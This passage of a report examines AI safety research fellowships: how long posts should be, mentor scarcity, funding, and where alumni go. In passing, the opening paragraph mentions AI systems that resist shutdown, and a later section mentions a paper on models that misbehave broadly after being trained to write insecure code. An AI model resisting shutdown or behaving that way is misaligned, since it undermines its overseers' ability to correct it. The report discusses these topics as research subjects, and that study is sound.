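One reply accepted the objection but argued that it matters less in practice, because many tasks people want done, such as making a profit, involve ranking every outcome. Participants can't settle this with an exercise, because it is a disagreement about which agents people will build. Iliad's course teaches what follows from dropping each of the usual assumptions about preferences, so a careful participant could construct the counterexample. They would still have to decide whether an AI system with gaps in its preferences is a curiosity or worth designing, perhaps because it would resist shutdown less.

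Choosing a problem is difficult for similar reasons. A lecturer can list the open questions about debate, but which one suits a person depends on what they can prove and how long they can work without progress. Iliad leaves this choice to the Fellowship, where a mentor can discuss it with one fellow at a time.

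## Appointments longer than a summer

Iliad expects its fellows to do substantial research in three months. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks Connectors, the researchers who link new theory to experiment, need 12 to 24 months. Several organisations now offer posts lasting six months to two years, partly because short programmes leave much research unfinished.

### Why ten weeks may not be enough

A newcomer to theory first has to learn what the field's problems are and which mathematics might help with them. Dovetail's leaders have estimated that this takes six weeks, or three months for people working part-time. On that estimate, a full-time fellow on a ten-week programme has four weeks left for research, and one in a year-long post has 46.

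The estimate matters less for people who arrive well prepared, and MATS tries to select such people. According to yams and colleagues, its research phase is so short that MATS finds it more reliable to choose applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. A theorist could also learn the background beforehand, for instance at the Iliad Intensive.

Results tend to come late, even for experimenters. MATS surveyed fellows who had stayed on for four more months in 2024, and almost all had wanted the extension because they were just starting to build momentum after ten weeks. They were still far from a publishable result. Few people in that cohort did theory, and theorists probably need longer, because someone who finds in week eight that a definition is wrong may have to start the proof again. The papers that Magdalena Wache and Santiago Cifuentes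 finished within months both built on existing definitions.

A theorist who leaves without a result has little to show an employer. Failed experiments still produce code and measurements, but a failed attempt at a definition may leave only notes. Few employers want Connectors without a strong record. yams and colleagues found that funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to speculative new agendas. An unproven theorist with an unfinished idea may therefore struggle to get a job or a grant to finish it.

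In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd called MATS "far from the ideal training ground for Connectors". It was too short, it selected fellows to suit established mentors, and its curriculum taught scientific and engineering skills more than how to come up with research ideas or spot gaps in a field. A longer programme would solve only the first of these problems, because someone who spends two years on a mentor's question may become very good at answering it without learning how to choose a question.

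Kidd did not explain how he arrived at 12 to 24 months. The figure is an experienced organiser's judgement about Connectors, most of whom can run experiments. Pure theorists may need a different amount of time.

### The longer posts

| Post | Length | Pay | Supervision | Open to theorists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension | 6 or 12 months | Monthly stipend, housing and computing power | Mentor and research manager | Yes, after the main programme |
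| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Advisers; a review about every 12 weeks | Yes, with a substantial body of work |
| PIBBSS affiliateship | 6 months, extendable to 12 | $5,000 a month in 2023; later $6,000–$10,000 | A call every two weeks; quarterly reports and retreats | Yes, but closed to new affiliates in March 2026 |
| Fields Institute postdoctoral fellowship | 2 years | C$70,000–C$90,000 a year | Mathematicians and AI safety researchers | Yes, with a doctorate, mainly for theory of neural networks |

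### The MATS extension

The MATS extension lasted four months in 2024, and it was offered for four to six months to the winter 2026 cohort. Fellows who start in January 2027 will be able to apply for six or twelve months. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got in, compared with 72% in 2024.

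In 2024 MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants to stay on after the main programme. Someone just starting the main programme has a lower chance of staying on, because not everyone applies. The cohort that had just finished had 63 fellows, so if all 36 came from it, about 57% of the cohort stayed on.

Applicants in 2024 also had to find their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS now arranges the funding itself. This probably helps theorists, since a mentor who has watched someone work for ten weeks may support an odd idea that a grant-maker would reject from a written application.

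Mentors usually meet fellows less often during the extension, and research managers provide more of the support. Fellows in 2024 found the managers more helpful during the extension than in the main programme, but managers can rarely judge whether a theorist's definition is a good one. Theorists therefore get more time for research but less expert criticism of their work.

About 75% of MATS's 2024 extension fellows published something, counting forum posts and code. When MATS asked how their output compared with their original goals, equal numbers said it had fallen short of, met or exceeded them. These findings are uncertain, because only 16 fellows answered the survey at the end and 18 answered another about five months later. MATS gave no separate figures for theorists. It has extended at least one project with a large theoretical part, Mateusz Piotrowski's study of how transformers update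 their beliefs.

### The MATS Residency

In August 2026 MATS announced a residency for experienced researchers who want to pursue their own agendas. It plans to take up to 30 people a year. Applications for the first intake close on 31 October 2026, so MATS has not yet chosen any residents. The first will start in early 2027.

MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks, and applicants choose one. Bridge is for accomplished people moving into AI safety from other fields, including philosophy, and helps them find a job afterwards. Anchor is a staff research post of one to two years for people who already know the field and want to work independently. Incubation is for founders of new research agendas, who may also want to start an organisation.

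MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* lists the areas its organisers are most excited about: the safe automation of alignment research, the evaluation and governance of AI, and the safety of systems that act autonomously or interact with one another. Agent foundations is not on the list, though a theory of how agents bargain or come to trust each other might fit the last area. Applicants may propose other work if they can explain how it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They don't need a doctorate or publications, but must submit a substantial work sample and two references. A theorist whose only research so far was ten weeks on a failed definition would find these hard to provide.

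MATS gives residents much more freedom than it gives fellows. *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes advisers as "a resource, not a line of oversight", and residents decide when to ask for their help. Formal reviews come about every 12 weeks, an interval longer than the autumn 2026 fellowship. Residents on the Anchor track also check in with a peer every two weeks from the second block. This arrangement suits a theorist who can already tell when a definition isn't working, but someone still learning to do that could spend three months on a flawed definition before a reviewer questioned it.

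Incubation applicants must describe their first 90 days and the evidence that would make them revise, pause or stop the project. A theorist can sometimes specify that evidence precisely. For example, someone looking for a decision algorithm with certain properties could agree to stop, or drop a property, if two of them turn out to conflict. But if the theorist has found no proof after 90 days, it is hard to know whether the idea is wrong or the proof is difficult.

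### Affiliates and postdocs

PIBBSS launched its affiliate programme in late 2023 as an experiment, hoping to hire two to six people over six months. After six months it reviewed whether to extend affiliates to a year, and it hoped eventually to offer some of them permanent jobs. Affiliates chose their own research, so the organisers looked for people with good judgement and a strong prior understanding of AI risk. PIBBSS gave updateless decision theory and theories of agency as examples of work it had supported, so theorists were eligible.

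By early 2025, PIBBSS had six affiliates. One was Fernando Rosas, an expert on complex systems with more than 125 journal articles, who had found no suitable way into AI safety until he attended a PIBBSS retreat. The programme's best-known success is still the work on computational mechanics that Adam Shai did as an affiliate. Lucas Teixeira, who called the affiliateship lower-variance than the summer fellowship, preferred quick tests on neural networks, and this influenced the choice of affiliates. A theorist with no experiment in mind may therefore have had a better chance with the fellowship.

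According to an unofficial copy of PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* from March 2026, the pay had risen to $6,000–$10,000 a month, but PrincInt was not actively enrolling new affiliates.

PrincInt has also set up two-year postdoctoral fellowships with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. The institute's Centre for Mathematical AI invites people with doctorates in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience to develop a mathematical basis for interpretability. Fellows might adapt methods from statistical physics to describe very large networks, or study how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The institute encourages applicants to interpret these subjects broadly, but work on Löb's theorem would be hard to fit within them.

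The selectors were due to start choosing fellows in February 2026, and the posts depended on funding. For a mathematician who might return to a university, a postdoc at a known institute has an advantage over a grant for independent work, because academic employers will recognise the postdoc even if the research produces only partial results.

### The case against longer posts

Longer posts cost more per person. A MATS fellow in winter 2027 will receive $19,200 over 12 weeks, while a resident on the lowest salary would receive $310,000 over two years, about as much as 16 fellows. Most of the difference comes from the length of the post, since the resident earns less than twice as much per week. These figures leave out housing, benefits and computing power. Computing power can cost more than the researcher, as MATS allows fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for it, according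 to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. Theorists who mainly write proofs need little computing power, so they are among the cheapest researchers to support for long periods.

PIBBSS estimated that supporting an affiliate for a year took $100,000, which would pay for about three summer fellows. In January 2025 it said it would spend extra money on fellows before affiliates, even though it wanted to give researchers a long-term home. Gavin Leech, the admissions volunteer, wrote that as far as he knew PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding in hand. If so, it could hardly promise anyone a two-year appointment.

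Funders also have to commit money before they know how good a researcher is. In the 2024 interviews, people in the field often recognised Connectors only once they were contributing or regularly talking with other researchers. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Giving such a person a two-year post might produce only poor theory, and without a benchmark it might take some time for anyone to notice.

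A long appointment may also delay a researcher's entry into a field that is changing quickly. In its funding request, PIBBSS gave significant weight to the possibility that superintelligent AI would arrive in roughly 3 to 15 years. If a researcher could join a safety team at once, the team loses two years of their work if they take a two-year residency instead. This objection is weaker for most theorists, who have few such offers and would do research throughout the residency, than for experimenters, who may become useful to an employer within months.

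### A short fellowship as a trial

Organisers can reduce the risk of a bad appointment by offering a short fellowship first and a longer post only to those who do well. Suppose that one newcomer in five can do good theoretical research. A funder who gives five newcomers the two-year post at $310,000 each spends $1.55 million and can expect, on average, one good researcher.

Now suppose the funder first pays for all five to do a 12-week fellowship, at a cost of $96,000 in stipends. Mentors then recommend 70% of the good researchers for the longer post but also, by mistake, 20% of the others. On average they recommend 0.7 good researchers and 0.8 others, and the total cost is

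$96,000 + 1.5 × $310,000 = $561,000

That comes to about $800,000 for each good researcher, roughly half the cost without a trial. The saving depends on the mentors' judgement. If they recommended both groups equally often, the fellowship would only add to the cost.

Mentors can probably learn a good deal about a theorist in 12 weeks, even if the theorist proves nothing. They can see whether a fellow notices a bad definition, gives it up and thinks of a better one. Most of the people yams and colleagues interviewed thought that the reliable way to identify strong Connectors was to have several experts talk with them at length, usually over some weeks. Fellowships last long enough for this, but many streams have only one expert. Organisers could improve the assessment by asking a second theorist to spend an hour or two with each fellow before deciding.

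Dovetail already uses its ten weeks as a trial. PrincInt has recruited staff in a similar way, hiring people on short contracts to work on a conference paper and considering the best of them for permanent jobs. The MATS extension is much less selective than the test in the example, since more than half of the 2024 cohort probably stayed on. But MATS is highly selective when it admits fellows, so most of them may deserve more time.

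A trial can also discourage the research that longer posts are meant to support. Fellows who want an extension at MATS need a strong project after only a few weeks, which gives them a reason to extend a published theorem instead of looking for a new definition. Mentors can counter this by telling fellows early that they will endorse someone who abandons a bad idea for good reasons, and by explaining those reasons to whoever decides on extensions.

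## How many senior theorists can supervise

A second theorist could help a mentor judge which fellows deserve a longer post, but agent foundations has few people to ask. Six theorists have a clear record of supervising newcomers in the programmes described so far, and only two of them lead streams at MATS in autumn 2026.

### Counting theorists

Nobody keeps a list of people who can supervise this work. The closest thing is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey that sorts the field's research by agenda and names people behind most agendas. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and draws only on public information, with about two hours spent on each entry. Its compilers say it mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about, so it may miss theorists who publish little.

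Four of the agendas concern agents in general: agent foundations, tiling agents (how an agent can modify itself or build a successor without losing its goals), Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and natural abstractions (whether different agents arrive at the same concepts). Counting each person once and leaving out Gergely Szűcs, who had left by mid-2025, the survey names at least 14 people under these agendas. Five of them were working on Dovetail's agenda in 2024, and three of those seem to have joined as students.

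The survey's estimates of full-time staff are vaguer. It lists three people for the learning-theoretic agenda, one to ten each for tiling agents and natural abstractions, and no figure for agent foundations, so the first three could total anywhere from 5 to 23. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put Alex Altair's project at one to ten, and he replied that it had averaged about two over the year.

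Another estimate from 2025, which counts staff by organisation, puts the number of full-time staff in technical AI safety at about 620. Only eight of them worked at organisations devoted mainly to agent foundations: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The estimate leaves out people without an organisation, such as Abram Demski and John Wentworth.

Fewer people can supervise the research than do it, and the number depends on what "senior" means. Nobody measures how well people spot poor definitions, so the table uses cruder tests.

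| Test of seniority | Who passes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the theory of agents | People named under the four agendas | At least 14 |
| Has supervised newcomers in a programme | Demski, Kosoy, Wentworth, Altair, Alfred Harwood, Richard Ngo | 6 |
| Has done so in more than one programme | Demski, Kosoy and Wentworth (MATS and PIBBSS); Altair (AI Safety Camp and Dovetail) | 4 |
| Leads a MATS stream on agency in autumn 2026 | Demski, Ngo | 2 |

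The six would become eight if we added Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who mentored at MATS and work on how agents bargain. A stricter reader might count three instead of four, leaving out Altair because he wrote in 2025 that he had not yet produced a result. Some of these numbers are probably slightly too low, because people also supervise colleagues and students outside the programmes. Even so, almost certainly fewer than 20 senior theorists have a visible record, and probably fewer than ten.

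### Why so few people mentor

MIRI used to be the obvious employer for senior theorists. It made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and kept a team of theorists after moving most of its effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new priority was public communication and policy. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop developing the most advanced AI for a very long time.

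MIRI then closed the agent foundations team, after considering whether to change its focus or make it an independent group with its own funding and MIRI as its legal sponsor. MIRI praised the team's work when they parted ways. Employers often praise departing staff, but the praise fits the reason MIRI gave, which was the time left and not the quality of the research. In a discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), one employee, speaking personally, said the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. MIRI still supports some alignment research, but much less than before.

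Demski, one of the few people able to supervise agent foundations, was on the team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet secured funding. He had spent much of his research time that year discussing the team's future, and then applying for grants and jobs. He later found a way to continue and now has a MATS stream.

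Others have moved to different work. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor in the first MATS pilot, now works at the AI company Anthropic, and Szűcs has left alignment. In most academic subjects, universities pay senior people to supervise as part of a permanent job. Few universities have posts in agent foundations, so theorists usually mentor on top of research funded by grants of a year or two.

Mentoring also takes time from that research. In MATS's survey of its winter 2023–24 mentors, Rocket and colleagues found that mentoring took time from existing projects for 74% of respondents. Some would otherwise have mentored for another programme, probably one of the two that Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, was running that winter. A new fellowship may therefore add fewer mentors to the field than it appears to.

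MATS has had few potential mentors to choose from. In the comments on *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023), an organiser wrote that despite a broad call for mentors, only about two people had offered whom MATS did not support. MATS had 15 mentors that summer, so it took roughly 15 of the 17 people who were willing, compared with 69 of 461 fellowship applicants.

This is the best direct evidence of a shortage of mentors, but it dates from 2023, covers every subject, and leaves out people who never offered because they expected MATS to refuse them. The organiser conceded that MATS could have reached more people. He or she also wrote that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors MATS took, and that MATS was looking for more varied funders so that it could support more speculative research. A theorist with an unusual agenda might reasonably have decided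 it was pointless to offer.

### How many fellows each mentor takes

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, summer 2022 | 20 | 14 | 1.4 |
| PIBBSS, summer 2023 | 18 | 11 | 1.6 |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The PIBBSS figure for 2023 includes a handful of fellows who had no mentor. If there were five, the other 13 shared 11 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The winter figure for MATS falls to 2.7 if all 23 people on its mentor list count.

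MATS's ratio of fellows to mentors has fallen sharply because MATS has recruited mentors faster than fellows. Part of the fall comes from how mentors are counted, since several may lead one stream together. Still, a programme with 100 mentors does not seem short of them. Agent foundations has gained little from the increase, going from one clear mentor in winter 2023–24 to two in autumn 2026.

The ratios show how many fellows mentors took, which may be fewer than they could have taken. The hours that mentors offer give a better idea of their capacity. With four fellows, Demski's weekly hour with each and two-hour group meeting at MATS come to

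4 × 1 + 2 = 6 hours a week

or 60 hours over a ten-week cohort. Each fellow gets three hours a week with him, but costs him only an hour and a half, because the group shares a meeting. At two or three hours each, which is common at the Alignment Research Center, four fellows would take 8 to 12 hours. Ngo spends about two days a week with his fellows, however many there are.

These figures leave out time spent reading drafts. With two hours a week of reading per fellow, a mentor would need 14 hours a week for four fellows, about a third of a working week. That is a lot for someone with their own research, but possible for ten weeks. If all six people with a record of supervising took four fellows once a year, agent foundations would have 24 supervised places a year, or 12 if only Demski, Kosoy and Wentworth did.

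### Whether supervisors can replace themselves

A field keeps its supervisors only if enough fellows become supervisors to make up for those who leave. Suppose each supervisor trains f fellows a year, a share p of fellows eventually become supervisors, and a share q of supervisors leave each year. In the long run, the number of supervisors grows only if

f × p > q

If each supervisor takes four fellows a year and 15% of supervisors leave annually, the number of supervisors grows only if p, the share of fellows who become supervisors, is above 3.75%, or about one in 27. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or the share of supervisors who leave for theorists.

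The rule leaves out how long fellows take to become supervisors. Suppose this takes five years, the field starts with six supervisors, and no earlier fellows are on the way to becoming supervisors. The number of supervisors in any year is then 85% of the previous year's number, plus 4p times the number five years earlier.

| Fellows who become supervisors | Supervisors who leave each year | Supervisors after 5 years | After 10 years |
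|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 | 15% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| One in 20 | 15% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| One in 10 | 15% | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| One in 20 | 7.5% | 5.3 | 7.9 |

One in 20 is enough for growth in the long run, but in this example the field only loses supervisors for the first five years and takes 19 years to get back to six. The example is too pessimistic for the real field, which already has former fellows at various stages.

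The last row suggests that halving the share of supervisors who leave does almost as much over ten years as doubling the share of fellows who become supervisors, and it helps immediately. It is probably easier too, because a grant-maker can pay a known theorist's salary now, while nobody knows how to make a fellow twice as likely to develop good judgement.

With numbers this small, averages don't predict any particular year well. If each of six supervisors has a 15% chance of leaving, there is a 38% chance that nobody leaves and a real chance that two or three do. The model also treats departures as independent, but several theorists lost their jobs at once when MIRI closed its team.

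### Doing without a senior mentor

After the 2022 PIBBSS fellowship, the organisers considered running part of the programme with less mentoring and making up for it with help from staff, contact between fellows and pairing with junior researchers. They expected this to be hard to do well. In 2023 they let a handful of fellows go without a mentor, but only if they were excited about the proposed research and had good evidence that the person could work independently. Ammann and Nešić judged afterwards that this had essentially worked well and could partly relieve the shortage of mentors.

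The organisers chose the fellows who needed supervision least, so we can learn little from their success about how a newcomer would do. These fellows also had the retreats and the organisers' comments on their reports. Two people ran the programme, working the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs between them. Letting strong researchers work alone usefully frees mentors' time for others, but a beginner in agent foundations might spend the whole summer on a definition that any specialist would have rejected.

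Junior supervisors can take on more beginners but have difficulty following the mathematics, as Altair found with four fellows on four different projects. Junior supervisors seem to do better when someone else has chosen the definitions, as with Santiago Cifuentes's paper at Dovetail. A senior theorist could therefore write a list of well-defined problems and leave most of the supervision to others, though the fellows would get less practice in choosing what to prove.

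Fellows can also help one another. One PIBBSS fellow in 2023 counted about ten actual or possible new collaborators and some 30 people they now felt able to ask about research. Peers are good at finding gaps in a proof, because anyone who follows the argument can see them, but they are worse at recognising an unproductive definition, since most have not yet seen one fail. Group teaching like Iliad's has the same limit.

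Senior theorists might use their time better by reading drafts than by holding weekly meetings. If a theorist spent two hours on each of the three reports that PIBBSS requires, each fellow would take six hours, compared with 15 on Demski's usual schedule. In the 60 hours Demski spends on four fellows, a reader could cover ten. Refine did something similar, but asked senior theorists to read participants' work only at the end, when their comments could no longer change it. Even with three readings, a fellow could follow a bad idea for a month before anyone objected, so this arrangement would suit people who already have some experience.

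### Whether money or jobs are the tighter limit

MATS has named mentors' time as its main constraint, but evidence from its cohorts suggests that money mattered at least as much. When it could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted for the winter 2023–24 cohort, it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the saving paid for about 18 more fellows. Without them, the cohort would have had 45 fellows, or 2.3 per mentor instead of 3.2. The mentors were able to supervise those 18, and some would have taken more.

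Fellows similarly reported that, by the end of that winter, mentorship was among the obstacles to an alignment career that had shrunk most, while funding had become a larger one. More than 60% said their publication record was an obstacle. But these fellows had just had mentors, so they would worry less about finding one, and few of them did theory, where mentors are scarcer.

The number of jobs looks like the tightest limit on producing new supervisors. If agent foundations trained 24 fellows a year and one in ten stayed, the field would need two or three new posts a year. Its organisations had about eight posts in total in 2025, so they would have to double in size in under four years. In the growth model, a shortage of jobs lowers the share of fellows who become supervisors and raises the share of supervisors who leave.

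Funding sources are also changing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Refine and for Dovetail's first fellows, is closing. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and will focus mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. The new fund could support theorists, but they will have to persuade its team that their work deserves funding.

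Money can't quickly fix a shortage of suitable researchers. ALTER's prize drew only one entry, and Kosoy thought she might not find a suitable third researcher for CORAL even with the money to pay one. In summer 2023, one MATS mentor received no application good enough to accept, so that mentor's time went unused.

In agent foundations, funding would probably be most useful if it went to people who can already supervise. At an illustrative $200,000 a year each, five senior posts would cost $1 million, about as much as stipends for 52 MATS fellows in winter 2027. Those 52 fellows could not all work on agent foundations, because they would need 13 supervisors with four fellows each.

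## What the alumni went on to do

Agent foundations needs some fellows to eventually replace its current supervisors, but no programme has published the share who do. Programmes mostly count alumni who work on AI safety in any role. The best-known figures come from MATS, which said in the call for its ninth cohort that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field.

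### How MATS counts its alumni

The next call, for summer 2026, gave roughly the same figures for alumni in general. This is a weaker claim, because about 75% of fellows continue into a MATS-funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Someone who finished the main programme in summer 2025 could still have been on a MATS stipend when the call appeared, and would presumably have counted as working in AI safety.

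MATS does not seem to have published how it calculated the 80% figure. In 2024 it said it was looking up where each former fellow worked, because its alumni survey was incomplete and the information is usually public. The figure may come from that search.

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four cohorts replied to a MATS survey, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control (ways of keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing independent alignment research, and MATS combined the two groups to get 78%. About 85 alumni did not reply, so the share for all alumni of these cohorts could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

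Independent research is a normal career in agent foundations, so MATS had good reason to count it as AI safety work, but some independent researchers may prefer to have a job. In late 2024 MATS asked 18 fellows what they were doing about five months after their extension. It reported that 61% worked full-time on AI safety, but only one was at a technical safety organisation. Six were doing independent research, four were working on doctorates and three had not found employment. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

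MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to an unsigned analysis of the survey. In the analysis's table, 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort work at AI safety organisations, but its text gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from one cohort as working at frontier AI companies and 94% of them as working at safety organisations, so the categories must overlap or the figures contain errors.

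None of these figures is for theorists alone. If 5% of MATS alumni did theory and all of them left the field, the overall figure would still be about 80% as long as 84% of the others stayed. The figure for founders is slightly more informative, because MATS names the organisations. Two of them, Timaeus and Simplex, use mathematical theories to study neural networks, but none of the organisations named works mainly on agent foundations.

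### Christopher Clay's dataset

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS. Several of the others train people for policy work, and one trains journalists. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged for himself who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. He described the results as directional. The share he found working in AI safety was very similar to MATS's own figure.

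His counts of people who did more than one fellowship depend less on his judgement. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

| Fellowship | People in the dataset | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| ERA (Cambridge) | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |

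The PIBBSS percentages represent five and three people, so they could easily have come out differently. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. One reader replied that a fellowship provides money and mentorship during a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. Theorists probably need longer than most, so a second fellowship may be a sensible substitute for a long-term position that nobody offers them.

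The dataset covers fewer than half of the at least 450 researchers MATS had counted by 2025, and about 31 of the roughly 50 PIBBSS had supported. The totals for the nine fellowships add up to 665, but this presumably counts some people twice because they attended two fellowships. Clay broke down his results by fellowship rather than by research subject, and he did not include Dovetail, Refine or Iliad.

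Clay estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, had joined the companies that build the most advanced AI, not counting those on safety teams. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) said they worked on AI capabilities. People who worry about these companies would count such jobs against a fellowship, but the total number of alumni outside the field doesn't distinguish them from other jobs.

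### Careers that began in theory

Alex Altair, who now supervises others at Dovetail, is the clearest example of a fellow who stayed in theory. Paul Riechers, a MATS fellow who co-founded Simplex, has also stayed close to theory, though he now tests it on neural networks. Both had help from several sources, since Altair had been at both MIRI and MATS before he supervised anyone, and Riechers already had his doctorate.

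Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research to the 2024 PIBBSS cohort, where he did experimental safety work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers use these to break a network's activity into separate features, each ideally representing one concept, and often treat the features as independent. Clarke found that some features occur together far more often than they would if they were independent, which suggests that a concept may be spread over several of them. PIBBSS thought he was very unlikely to have moved from biomedical research without the programme.

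Martín Soto began with a project on updateless decision theory that Abram Demski mentored. He was still writing about the subject in 2024, but in 2025 he co-authored *Emergent Misalignment*, an experimental paper on language models that misbehave in many situations after being trained to write insecure code. Soto would count as a success in a tally of alumni who work in AI safety, though perhaps not to a funder who wanted more decision theorists.

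Three other PIBBSS fellows have had academic careers, but two held university posts before they joined. Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law, and the fellowship helped him turn to AI. In one paper, he proposed strict liability and punitive damages, especially for uninsurable risks.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, worked on singular learning theory. The free energy, a central quantity in the theory, measures how well a model explains its data after allowing for its complexity. The standard formula for it is an approximation for large amounts of data, and Liokumovich derived further terms that make it more accurate. He planned to keep working with researchers in the field and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Alignment research would then gain a supervisor with a permanent employer, though one working on the theory of neural networks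 rather than agent foundations.

Agustín Martínez Suñé used automated planning to give measurable safety guarantees for agents built on language models. PIBBSS said the fellowship led directly to an informal offer for him of a postdoctoral post at a leading university. He also began setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina.

Of these seven people, two have stayed in or near theory, two have done experimental work, three have academic careers and none has left the field. This is weak evidence about alumni in general, because most of the seven are known through organisers who were describing their successes. PIBBSS's account of its 2024 cohort lists projects by 12 people but mentions a next step or plan for only four, including Clarke, Liokumovich and Martínez Suñé. The fourth, Shaun Raviv, planned to write journalism about AI safety. Magdalena Wache is among the other eight,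 and her paper on causation shows only that she was still doing theory three months after the fellowship.

Nora and Dusan named some destinations of their alumni from the 2023 cohort, including the research organisation Apart and university teaching on AI safety, but did not say who went where. Their list therefore doesn't show whether Cecilia Wood, who worked on agents that can change their own goals, continued in theory.

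MATS fellows who had agent foundations mentors are even harder to track. Posts by Vanessa Kosoy's former scholars don't show whether they still work on her agenda, and papers have the same limitation. For example, MATS's website lists a paper by Foxabbott, Subramani and colleagues that extends a mathematical model of strategic behaviour to agents that disagree about what sort of opponents they face, and proves that equilibria still exist. The page names Jack Foxabbott as the MATS fellow but doesn't mention his mentor or later career.

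Organisers would be less likely to put forward some of the alumni who replied to MATS's 2024 survey. One was a postdoc on other subjects who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had applied for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that they would make much difference. A third was doing "prosaic agent foundations" on a team that MIRI has since closed. A fourth was trying to break neural networks into parts because they believed agent foundations could not start properly until this worked. That person would count as an experimenter in this report, though their reason for doing experiments was theoretical.

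### Why these careers don't show what a programme added

Even if 80% of a programme's alumni work in AI safety, the programme's effect on their careers depends on what they would have done otherwise. In winter 2023–24, 24% of MATS fellows said they might otherwise have spent those months on independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% on alignment research with a mentor, and 21% working at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap.

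Programmes select people who are likely to do well anyway. Ryan Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS alumni were "overdetermined to be great researchers", and that references from leading researchers also helped them succeed. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Such people might have found another way into the field.

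Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp, for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field anyway.

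Programmes usually ask alumni to estimate the effect themselves. MATS reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of respondents had published alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to those who had. MATS also combined "possibly", a weak answer, with "probably". Alumni can judge whether a mentor suggested the idea for a paper, but will find it harder to judge what they would have done with another mentor or with six months alone.

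Successes are easier to find, because people whose careers changed little, or who gave up, have less reason to write a testimonial or answer a survey. MATS publishes testimonials from founders, including one from Marius Hobbhahn, who says that Apollo Research, a safety organisation he leads, would almost certainly not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

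Thomas-Walters argues that a programme makes the field grow only if the fellow would not otherwise have got a job in it and no equally good person would have taken that job instead. The second condition may matter a lot in agent foundations, which had about eight posts at dedicated organisations in 2025. If a fellowship trains one more candidate for such a post, the main effect may be that someone else doesn't get it. Founders are different because they can create posts, as Altair did for the fellows who now hold them.

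### Following the people who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If the two groups were almost equally promising when they applied, later differences between them are mostly due to the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Other researchers have used it or similar comparisons to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

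The organisers would first choose the outcome to measure. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publication as a secondary measure. They would then use scores from past applications to select people on both sides of the cutoff, and look up their careers on public pages. Ideally, whoever did this would not know who had been admitted. The study would not require programmes to change their admissions or alumni to answer a survey, but the organisers would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

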